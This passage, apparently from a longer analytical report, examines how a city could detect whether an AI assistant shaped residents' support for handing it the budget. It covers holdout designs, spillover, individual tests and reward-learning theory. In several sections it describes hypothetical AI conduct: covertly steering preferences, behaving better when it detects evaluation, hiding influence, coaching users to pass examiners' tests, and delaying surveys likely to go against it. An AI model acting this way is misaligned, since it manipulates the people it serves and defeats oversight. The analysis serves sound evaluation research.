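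Some of those 8 points could come from familiarity, since people may prefer the assistant they know. To rule this out, the city could have the proposal name only "an AI assistant to be chosen later". It could then draw lots to decide which assistant would get the job if the proposal passed, and tell the assistants the result but not the residents. If support still rose more among users of the assistant that won the draw, familiarity could not be the reason.

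### When influence reaches the holdout group

Members of the holdout group hear the assistant's phrases from neighbours who use it, and perhaps read letters to the newspaper that it helped to write. Statisticians call this interference. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a situation in which a person's outcome depends on other people's treatment as well as their own, and explains that an analysis must account for it to be valid.

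Let E be the assistant's full effect, m the change that would have occurred without it, and s the share of the effect that reaches the holdout group. The users' change is m + E = 22, and the holdout group's change is m + sE = 9. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − s)E = 13, so E = 13/(1 − s).

| Share reaching the holdout group | Full effect of the assistant | Change without the assistant |
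|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | +9 points |
| A quarter | 17.3 points | +4.7 points |
| Half | 26 points | −4 points |

If half the effect reaches the holdout group (s = 50%), support would have fallen from 40% to 36% without the assistant. The simple comparison would then have missed half of the assistant's influence and shown support rising without the assistant when it would have fallen. Support would have fallen without the assistant for any s above about 41%. At s = 50%, correcting for the contamination also raises the margin of error from about 4 points to about 9, even if the city knows s exactly.

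To estimate s, the city needs the number of users around each member of the holdout group to vary. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) gives conditions under which researchers can treat a person's outcome as depending only on how many of their neighbours receive the treatment. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) lists several suitable designs, including randomised saturation, in which researchers vary the treated share from one group to another.

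Suppose the city gives the assistant to nearly everyone in some districts and to half the people in others. Support in the holdout group is 49% in the first set of districts and 42.5% in the second. If the effect is proportional to the share of users, support would be 36% where nobody had the assistant, as in the last row of the table.

Both the straight line and the idea that influence stops at a district's border are assumptions. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026) studies influence that extends beyond a person's direct contacts, and derives the bias that results when researchers are wrong about how far it extends. For example, a resident whose friends don't use the assistant may still read a newspaper whose reporters do. Keeping the assistant out of whole districts reduces contact between users and non-users, but it makes the estimate less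 certain, because the city has few districts and each can have its own scandal or new bus line that also changes preferences.

Contamination can be small. In one simulation in *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023), treating a small part of a social network raised activity among the 490,000 untreated people by only 0.05%. The effect was stronger among direct neighbours, and it tends to vanish as the treated share approaches zero. In the city, by contrast, nearly everyone uses the assistant, and the small holdout group is surrounded by users. A small pilot before launch would have given a cleaner measurement than a small holdout group afterwards.

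### Slow drift and the loss of an untouched group

A firm can miss a slow change in opinion that it would detect if the change happened all at once. If the assistant adds just over a point a month, the difference from the holdout group does not exceed the 4-point margin until about April. If the firm releases a new version each quarter and compares opinion under it only with opinion under the previous version, it could see four differences of about 3 points, dismiss each as chance, and miss the 13-point total. The firm therefore has to keep the baseline fixed at the launch.

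Comparing versions of a system can also miss effects that all the versions share. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment over several sessions in which people felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful over time, by about the same amount in every experimental group. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed opinions. If they had compared the models only with one another and not with the travel group, they could have concluded that chatbots hardly affect people's views.

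A change measured right after a conversation may not last, so the city also needs a later survey. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for sharing their feelings in future. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect could have been temporary. The researchers therefore worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which people talked with an AI every day for a month.

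People whom AI systems have not influenced are also getting harder to find. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults say they use AI daily. People in the holdout group who don't use the city's assistant can still ask another company's chatbot about the budget. If both systems favour AI management, comparing the holdout group with the assistant's users will understate the systems' combined influence.

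One alternative is to take the system away from a random group and see what changes. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which researchers had people deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American elections. News consumption and political polarisation fell, and people reported greater wellbeing. But withdrawal reveals only effects that wear off. If the assistant had permanently changed residents' preferences, those who stopped using it in December would still support the handover in January, and the test would detect no influence.

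The other option is to reconstruct the missing baseline. Carroll and colleagues extend their method to users whom a recommender has already influenced. One model estimates a person's initial preferences from their later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The city could try this with the assistant's logs from January, before much had changed. But the result would depend on a model that nobody could check against people the assistant had not influenced, so it is a poor substitute for a holdout group, which the city could have set up at launch.

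### When measurement changes behaviour

An assistant might behave better with residents who are taking part in the study. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on recent Claude models describe high overall honesty, with exceptions related to the models' awareness of graders and tests. The firm must know who is in the holdout group to block their accounts, but it doesn't need to know which 1,000 of its users the pollsters are following. The pollsters should keep that list to themselves and contact people outside the app. Residents may still mention the survey to the assistant, and taking part may change how they behave.

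The city can check for both problems by interviewing some people only at the end. Because it assigned people at random, it can compare the groups without their January answers. Suppose December support is 62% among users interviewed only then and 55% among users also interviewed in January. In the holdout group, it is 49% with or without the January interview. The January interview then reduced the assistant's effect from 13 points to 6. The assistant may have been more careful with people who mentioned the survey, or the interview may have made people more alert to what the assistant told them. If the logs show that the assistant answered the same questions differently in the two groups of users, its behaviour is at least part of the reason.

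A system that understood the study could also hide its influence by extending it to the holdout group. It might encourage users to talk to friends who did not have the assistant, which would raise support in that group and shrink the measured difference. The examiner should therefore check how often the assistant suggested that users share something with others, and whether it did so more often when the subject was the budget.

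## Testing whether one person's preference survives examination

Of every 100 residents, 62 support the handover, and the comparison with the holdout group suggests that 13 of them do so because of the assistant. The comparison cannot show which 13. Ruth may be one of them, or she may have come to support the handover during the year for her own reasons. To find out, an examiner has to change something about her situation and see whether she still wants it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper on manipulation that there was no broadly accepted way to demonstrate manipulation by AI systems, even for researchers with access to the model. An examiner can borrow procedures from later experiments, though most of those experiments measured averages and did not try to classify individuals.

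If Ruth fails a test, her preference probably depended on something the assistant did. Whether that makes it engineered depends on the city's standard.

### Telling her how the assistant influenced her

The examiner tells Ruth what the assistant stood to gain and uses the log to show her how the assistant sorted her requests and prompted her to delegate. Ruth then answers the budget question again in private.

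This test draws on work on hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Someone who knows about an influence can discount or resist it. If Ruth's support depended on her not knowing about the sorting of requests, her support should weaken once she learns of it.

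Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has Claude apply a similar test to itself. It treats an influence as a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude would not be comfortable sharing it or expects the person to be upset to learn of it. The first condition is of little use to an examiner, because a system with a hidden goal could claim to be comfortable. The second is more useful, because the examiner can tell Ruth about the influence and see whether she is upset. But a system could also pass this test by changing Ruth until she no longer minded, just as it could shape the values by which she endorses the handover. Anthropic offers the test only as a heuristic for the model's own judgement.

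Telling people beforehand how a chatbot will try to persuade them can weaken its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, which nearly everyone in both groups had worked out anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions in advance, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and their support rose by 6.3 points. About half of the effect therefore remained despite full disclosure. Some of that remaining effect may have been sound, because people can know a speaker's motive and still find the facts convincing.

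Ruth will hear about the influence only after a year of it, and the evidence on late disclosure is less encouraging. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when a search page ranked those books higher, and 61.2% of the time when a chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Everyone could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose again after the researchers had explained the promotion and named the sponsored books. Among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

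A rough calculation suggests that such a debriefing might miss many people. The persuasive chatbot steered about 39 in every 100 people to a sponsored book. About 35 in every 100 kept their book at first, and if they were as likely as anyone else to have been steered, about 14 of them had chosen their book because of the chatbot. If nobody switched from the dollar back to the book after the debriefing, at most 5 of those 14 changed their minds, little more than a third. The measure is crude because nobody could exchange the book for a different one. The number keeping their book also fell just as much among people who had seen warnings and "Sponsored" labels throughout, so some of them may have been reacting to the debriefing itself rather than to anything new in it.

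A debriefing may also change what people think of the adviser without changing what they want. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. In the control group, the advice's average accuracy rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9 after the debriefing, and people also rated it as more biased. These ratings measure trust in the advice. Ruth could trust the assistant less and still want it to run the budget.

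Disclosure can also put people off a sound preference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists. A chatbot instructed to stay truthful argued for the consensus. It persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party, although its instructions were the same for everyone. Ruth might similarly drop a well-founded preference because the disclosure annoyed her. The examiner can allow for this by asking her again a week later, when the irritation may have passed.

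### Independent advice and the strongest opposing case

Ruth's preference may depend on something the assistant left out. To check, the examiner asks an adviser with no stake in the vote, such as a retired auditor from another city or an AI system from an unrelated company, to compare every option for her, including the one in which the council keeps the final say. If Ruth switches to that option as soon as she hears of it, her support for the handover depended on not knowing about it.

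The examiner should write the question put to the adviser, because Ruth may repeat the assistant's framing. "Should experts or politicians run the budget?" can lead to a different answer than "Who should be able to replace the people who run the budget?" An AI adviser may also share the assistant's leanings if both systems learned from similar material. Any adviser can influence Ruth's preference too, so if she changes her mind, the examiner should consult a second adviser before concluding much from the change.

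A harder test is to have someone who opposes the handover make the strongest case against it. The closest experiment was about beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for it. Their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and in a second conversation the model rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below where it started.

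This shows that correction can work, but also that the test itself changes what people believe. In a follow-up experiment, one participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The first conversation raised this to 99%, and the second lowered it to 10%. The 10% reflects both conversations, so it would be a mistake to treat it as what the participant had believed all along.

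A skilled opponent might also change the mind of a resident who had favoured the handover for years. To find out how often this happens, the examiner can present the same case to supporters in the holdout group. If they stop supporting the handover as often as the assistant's users do, a change of mind is not evidence of shaping. The rebuttals in the experiment could also correct false claims. The city's assistant made none, so its opponent would have to supply missing considerations instead, and Costello and colleagues did not test whether that reverses an effect equally well.

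### Waiting without the assistant

In this test, Ruth goes several weeks without the assistant and then answers the question again. Much of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within a month, so a preference that depended on frequent reminders or a pleasant mood should fade too.

Suppose again that people vote yes if their agreement is above 50 out of 100, and that 40% of the assistant's effect remains after a month. If the assistant raised one resident's agreement from 40 to 60, it will fall to 48 after a month and she will vote no. If the assistant raised her neighbour's agreement from 45 to 75, it will fall to 57 and he will still vote yes. Both would have voted no without the assistant, but the test identifies only the resident, whose agreement the assistant raised less.

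Other effects may hardly fade. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a simulated medical task in which people who had worked with a biased AI system's recommendations kept making the same kind of error without it. It would also be a mistake to treat fading as proof of manipulation, because people forget good arguments too. In the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, the humans' effect had almost disappeared after ten months, which is no reason to think they had manipulated anyone.

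Losing the assistant can change Ruth's answer. If she has spent three weeks waiting on the council's phone line, she may want the handover more than before. So the examiner should keep her everyday services running some other way, and ask separately whether she misses the assistant's help with errands and whether she wants it to control public money.

### Comparing her with her earlier self

In January, Ruth wrote to a councillor that she would rather have slow people she could vote out than fast ones she couldn't. The examiner shows her the letter and asks what has changed. She may point to something she learned, which the examiner can check. If she insists she never thought that way, she has at least lost track of how her view developed. The letter has to come from outside the assistant's records, because an assistant that held the only copy of her earlier statements could choose which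 ones she sees.

Researchers have used this comparison to sort people one at a time. *Enhancing misinformation correction* counted people as having moved if they had shifted at least half a point from their first opinion towards a piece of misinformation. Of 876 people, 504 had moved. After the researchers retracted the misinformation, 364 of those 504, nearly three-quarters, were still at least half a point from their first opinion.

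Such counts include some people whose answers would have varied anyway. Suppose Ruth's view never changes, but each answer she gives on a scale from 0 to 100 varies at random with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 14, so the two will differ by 20 points or more about 16% of the time. If the examiner averages her answers to four differently worded questions on each occasion, and the random variation in each is independent, that chance falls to about 0.5%. One old letter is therefore weak evidence, and few residents will have left several.

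Before showing Ruth the log, the examiner can also ask her which experiences changed her mind. If she names a road repair she first heard about in November, but she was already telling friends in August that she favoured the handover, the repair cannot have been the original cause. If the log confirms the cause she names, her account is more credible, though it may still leave out the influence that mattered most.

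*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports a study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. In the choice blindness experiments, people even gave reasons for choices they had never made.

In the e-book experiment, only 22.3% of people with the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but when those people named the books they thought it had promoted, they were right about 80% of the time. This suggests that an examiner should give weight to Ruth's account if she can describe how the assistant steered her, and much less to a sincere statement that it did not.

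### What a pass or a fail is worth

Suppose a test flags 60% of the 13 people who support the handover because of the assistant, and wrongly flags 15% of the other 49 supporters. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the assistant turned nobody against the handover.

| Per 100 residents | Owe their support to the assistant | Would support the handover anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
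| Flagged | 7.8 | 7.35 | 15.15 |
| Cleared | 5.2 | 41.65 | 46.85 |
| Total | 13 | 49 | 62 |

Before the test, a randomly chosen supporter has a 21% chance of being among the 13. That rises to about 51% if the test flags them and falls to about 11% if it clears them. So if Ruth fails, the assistant is about as likely as not to have been responsible, and if she passes, the chance that it was is roughly half what it was before the test.

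If the assistant also turned 5 residents against the handover, it must have won 18 over to produce a net gain of 13. With the same error rates, about 62% of those flagged and about 16% of those cleared would then owe their support to the assistant.

The city could estimate a real test's error rates from the holdout group. Any supporter the test flags in that group is a false alarm, unless the assistant influenced them through neighbours. If the test flags 15% of supporters in the holdout group and 24.4% of supporters among users, then it would flag about 60% of those the assistant won over. This also assumes that the other 49 supporters react to the test as supporters in the holdout group do. The uncertainty in the 13-point estimate carries over into the 60%.

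### How a capable system could prepare people for the tests

A system that expected Ruth to face these tests could spend the year preparing her to pass them. In spring it might mention in passing that it would gain from the handover and that it has to choose what to show her, so that a later disclosure wouldn't surprise her. It could tell her which outside advisers to trust. To help her preference last through a month's wait, it could have her write down her reasons, repeat them at intervals and put a sign in her window. It could present weak versions of the council's arguments for her to refute, which psychologists call inoculation, so that the strong versions seem familiar and already answered. It could also give her an explanation for her change, such as that she distrusted experts until she saw what they could do. She could then use it to explain away the January letter and to answer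 the question about what changed her mind.

The assistant would not need a plan to do this. Suppose the firm tests a sample of users each quarter and keeps the version of the assistant whose users pass most often. That favours versions that don't shape users' preferences, but also versions that shape them in ways the tests miss. Similarly, when researchers vetoed a model's false booking claims, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

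In the invented figures, preparation causes the test to flag fewer of the 13, while the false alarms among the other 49 stay the same.

| Share of the 13 that the test flags | Flagged people who owe their support to the assistant | Cleared people who owe it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 11% |
| 30% | 35% | 18% |
| 15% | 21% | 21% |
| 5% | 8% | 23% |

At 15%, the test flags both kinds of supporter equally often, so neither result is evidence of whether the assistant prepared Ruth. At 5%, failing the test would be a sign that the assistant had not prepared her and that her support was probably her own.

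Current models can hide their influence to some extent, but they lose some of it when they do. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to conceal its aim, the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, and the share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. A more capable system might hide its influence without losing as much of it, but the experiment cannot show whether it would.

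Good teachers also admit their own leanings, rehearse objections with students and encourage them to put their reasons in their own words. If Ruth passes because she has understood the question thoroughly, the city has nothing to object to. To tell whether the assistant taught her or only prepared her to pass, the examiner can compare the objections it rehearsed with her in the log with those the council's supporters actually make, and check whether it included the strongest ones, as a good teacher would have.

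### Making preparation harder

An examiner gains most from combining tests that misjudge different people. If a second test had the same invented error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 81% of those who failed both would owe their support to the assistant, compared with about 6% of those who passed both. If both tests misjudged the same people, the second would add nothing. Disclosure and the question about what changed her mind are likely to misjudge the same people, because both rely on Ruth recognising an influence when she sees it. A wait and a strong opposing case make a better pair, because a preference that lasts a month may still change when she hears an argument that is new to her.

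The assistant and the firm that makes it should not help design the tests. The city can publish its standard and its method of estimating error rates in advance, but keep the questions, outside advisers and opposing arguments secret until the interviews. It can also draw lots to decide which tests each resident takes, so that an assistant would have to prepare people for all of them. The firm should not see individual results or use them to choose between versions of the assistant. Disclosure still depends on the firm's cooperation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a statement of purpose can mislead because it relies on what the operator reports, and argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit.

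These precautions help less as the system becomes more capable. A system that has a detailed model of Ruth could predict most of the opposing arguments without seeing the list, and the city cannot independently check how thoroughly it has prepared her. Her passing the test should therefore be treated as weak evidence if the assistant had a strong incentive, a year of access and the ability to predict her reactions. The examiner would learn more from what the assistant did, such as whether it left out the same option in hundreds of conversations, because that evidence does not depend on how Ruth responds to the test.

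## Learning values from people the system has influenced

Each January, the firm behind the city's assistant retrains it on what residents chose, rated and said during the past year, including their December answers, so that the next version will serve them better. The December data will show that 62% of residents want the assistant to run the budget, but not that about 13 of those percentage points came from the previous version's influence. The new version will therefore treat the handover as what the majority wants and select its stories and suggestions accordingly. The next year's data will then come from people the assistant has influenced further.

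Gârbacea calls this kind of shaping "preference laundering". Over a long interaction, a system's objectives become part of its users' preferences, and the system then appears to serve the users' wishes.

The loop also weakens a safeguard. In Russell's approach, an AI system defers to people because it is unsure what they want. If the assistant raised support to 95%, residents' answers would leave it with little uncertainty and so less reason to defer to them, even though it had learned nothing about what they wanted before it arrived.

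*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem as a gap between the intended reward function, which rewards what the designers want, and the implemented one, which is the program that produces the system's score. Designers often train the implemented function on human feedback, hoping it will come to match the intended one. Whether it does depends on conditions such as the system not interfering with the feedback. A system that interferes may raise its score without doing its task any better, which the paper calls feedback tampering.

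### When the learner can affect what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success is easier for a banker, so a child who learns the banker goal will earn a reward of 10, and a child who learns the doctor goal will earn 1.

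Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
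| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker for certain | Doctor for certain | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it. If they disagree, the child's goal depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the parents settles it. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child can't improve its odds, because asking either parent gives an expected reward of 5.5. But if the child knows in advance that the parents disagree and what each will say, it can choose its own goal. It asks the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1.

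The formal definitions use histories. A history h is a complete sequence of the learner's actions and observations, and the learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. Learning is unriggable if

Σₕ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π the learner could follow, and this must also hold from every later point in a history. It is riggable otherwise. Learning is uninfluenceable if

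P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where μ stands for the possible environments. The learner's actions then help it find out which environment it is in, but the reward function depends only on the environment.

An unriggable learner can still change its estimate whenever it observes something new, but it cannot choose a policy that it expects to push the estimate in a particular direction.

The city's assistant can do this. Suppose that if it had only given out bus times, support would have reached the holdout group's 49%. Under the policy it actually followed, support reached 62%. If the next version weights the two goals by residents' support, the results are:

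- 0.49 × handover + 0.51 × council under the first policy
- 0.62 × handover + 0.38 × council under the second

The expected result of the learning process depends on the assistant's policy, so the process is riggable. Riggability, like an influence incentive, doesn't show that the assistant planned anything or that its influence was wrong. An assistant that could publish or withhold accurate repair times would also affect what it later learned from residents.

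Rigging can work without changing anyone's mind. The child chooses which parent to ask but doesn't change either parent's opinion. The assistant could similarly raise the support it measures by surveying its most regular users, or by asking for a rating only after a task has gone well.

### Bad bargains and lost chess games

A riggable learner may choose an action that scores lower than an alternative under every one of its possible goals. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her leads to the banker goal and a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor goal and a reward of 1, so the child asks her. But under the banker goal, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10, and under the doctor goal, they score 0 and 1. The child still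 asks the mother because her answer makes banker the goal used to calculate its reward.

The assistant could face the same trade-off. Suppose it would earn 10 points if it learned that residents want the handover and 4 if it learned that they want the council. To steer them toward the handover, it would have to neglect errands, losing 2 points whichever they want. It would earn 8 points by steering them and 4 by leaving them alone, so it would neglect the errands even though neither the handover's supporters nor the council's would want that.

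Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learners never make such bargains. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when its best policy would make one under some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages. A riggable system may therefore behave sensibly with its present goals but make this kind of wasteful bargain after such a relabelling.

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

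The city would have a similar problem if it checked only its overall totals. Suppose people on old streets want quick repairs and people on new streets want careful ones, but the assistant can more easily arrange the opposite. If the assistant persuaded equal numbers from each group to switch, its work would become easier and the totals would stay the same.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child who finds all four combinations equally likely, the construction assigns these goals:

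- If both parents would say banker, the goal is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor.
- If both would say doctor, it is 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker.
- If they would disagree, it is half of each.

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to say banker or doctor. The average of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor is the banker goal, as required. But neither parent gave the child the goal 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor.

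The two processes have the same averages, so the same behaviour is best under both. The agent therefore still makes the swap and loses on purpose in an uninfluenceable version of the chess example. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the learner from changing its target, but doesn't ensure that somebody chose the right one.

### Asking what people would have wanted

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. They explain it with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago cannot change its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence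 of what would otherwise have been there.

Formally, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and let

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

The learner estimates what it would have learned if it had followed the default policy, whatever it actually does. In the city example, the default could be an assistant that only gives bus times. The target would then be what residents would have wanted in December if they had used that assistant.

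The researchers tested the idea in a small grid where an agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a weight of one half. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, while the counterfactual agent uses what it would have learned by going to the mother.

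| What the parents will say | Standard agent, by its own learned goal | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but either is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker goal becomes certain only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents because asking would commit it to the doctor goal. It leaves its goal formally undecided and collects the money, which has no value under the correct goal. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and he gives the wrong answer half the time.

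The second row suggests that an assistant that expects a public consultation to go against it has a reason to keep the question open, especially if it may act on its own best guess in the meantime. In the city, the examiner can check whether the assistant advised delaying surveys that were likely to go against it.

The counterfactual agent succeeds because it knows what the default policy would have revealed. The city only has an estimate. If the city tells the assistant to serve whatever the holdout group says in December, the assistant can change its own goal by influencing the group's members through their neighbours.

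Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Uninfluenceable learning therefore requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. If the city council discovers in June that its method of counting support is wrong, it will want to change the method, but doing so then gives the assistant a chance to influence whoever makes the change.

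### Taking preferences out of the assistant's plan

Another approach lets the assistant affect people but removes its reason for doing so deliberately. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from the assistant's decisions through parts of the world to its score. As Everitt and colleagues explain, influencing something can be a means to a higher score only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to the score. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive.

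Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences fit this description. Rewarding a system for giving people the right preferences would require ranking preferences, and there may be no ethical way to do that. A path-specific objective instead counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part.

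Suppose the assistant can answer Ruth's question plainly or with flattery. The plain answer solves her problem and earns 5 points. The flattering one takes longer to get to the point and earns 4, but it makes her fonder of the assistant, which raises her later ratings by 3 points.

| Reply | Direct effect | Effect through her fondness | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
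| Plain | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

To get the path-specific score, the designers take the plain reply as the default. They score the flattering reply as if Ruth's fondness had developed the way it would after the plain one. The gain of 3 points disappears, so the assistant answers plainly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in their general model, a system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part of the world as a means to reward.

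The assistant may still change Ruth's preferences as a side effect. If flattery also helped people finish forms and its direct effect rose to 6 points, the assistant would flatter her and she would grow fonder of it. The objective gives it no reason to seek or avoid that result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

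Some researchers suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. This is less reassuring when one assistant handles most of a city's conversations, because people then encounter fewer competing influences. In a four-week experiment with warm and cold chatbots, the warm versions increased people's attachment even though the models had nothing to gain from it.

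The calculation also needs a causal model, which has to rest partly on assumptions. For effects that last longer than one step, the designers need to know how Ruth would behave if she had received the flattering reply but her fondness had developed as if she had received the plain one. No experiment can produce that combination. If the designers wrongly assume that the topics she raises don't depend on her fondness, the assistant will get credit for influencing her through those topics.

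### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Farquhar and colleagues score an action by the preferences people would have had under a default. Carroll and colleagues group this approach with others that rely on how preferences would have developed without the system. This is one of eight objectives they compare, each of which relies on a different version of the person's preferences.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What shaping it permits | When it freezes values or recommends inaction |
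|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Any shaping whose later gains exceed its early cost | It does neither by design |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Almost any shaping that leaves the person pleased with what happened | It does neither by design, but ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Shaping that serves the original wishes, even if the person later hates the result | It tends to freeze the starting values |
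| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Shaping that this version of the person would approve | It gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but only under policies that leave their natural course unchanged | None | It often leaves inaction as the best policy |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, counting only the next step | Shaping that pays immediately, such as clickbait | It has no general tendency to do either, but keeps serving whatever the person wants now |
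| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Whatever that version approves | It can freeze the chosen values, and the designers must defend their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only shaping that no version rates below inaction | It recommends inaction when the versions disagree too much |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the rule that protects Bob but also forbids nudging Diana. "Pareto" also rules out any policy that passes UD if another is at least as good for every version of the person and better for some. Each of the other seven objectives can, in some situations, favour a policy that at least one version would rate below having no system.

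Derek's case shows that using people's natural preferences does not always remove the incentive to shape them. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition to be a poet. A system that serves the preferences he would have had will therefore push him into the poet's life he comes to dislike, just as one that serves his initial preferences does.

The choice of objective could decide the city's vote. Support for the handover is 40% under initial preferences and about 49% under natural ones, so a majority rule favours the council in both cases, although the 49% is within the margin of error of a majority. Under final preferences, support is 62%, which favours the assistant. A real-time objective would favour the council at the start of the year and the assistant by the end. More data would make these percentages more precise, but the city would still have to decide which one it should use.

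Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Even assuming that the system knows every reachable version of the person and how each one develops, they find no objective that avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution. They suggest that if no action is acceptable to every version, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. The city's own standard is closest to a privileged reward. It still requires a value judgement, but makes residents or their representatives responsible for it.

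Carroll and colleagues point out that frequent retraining may not remove the problem. Even if a firm relearns values every month instead of relying on January's, Ruth will say in each new survey that she wants the handover if the assistant has already won her over.

### How the question affects the answer

People give imperfect evidence of what they want even when no system has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues note that current methods may lead a system to infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose, or that people who click on clickbait prefer it. To correct for such errors, the system needs a model of how people's answers and choices depart from their values. Earlier work has shown that it cannot in general learn this model from behaviour alone.

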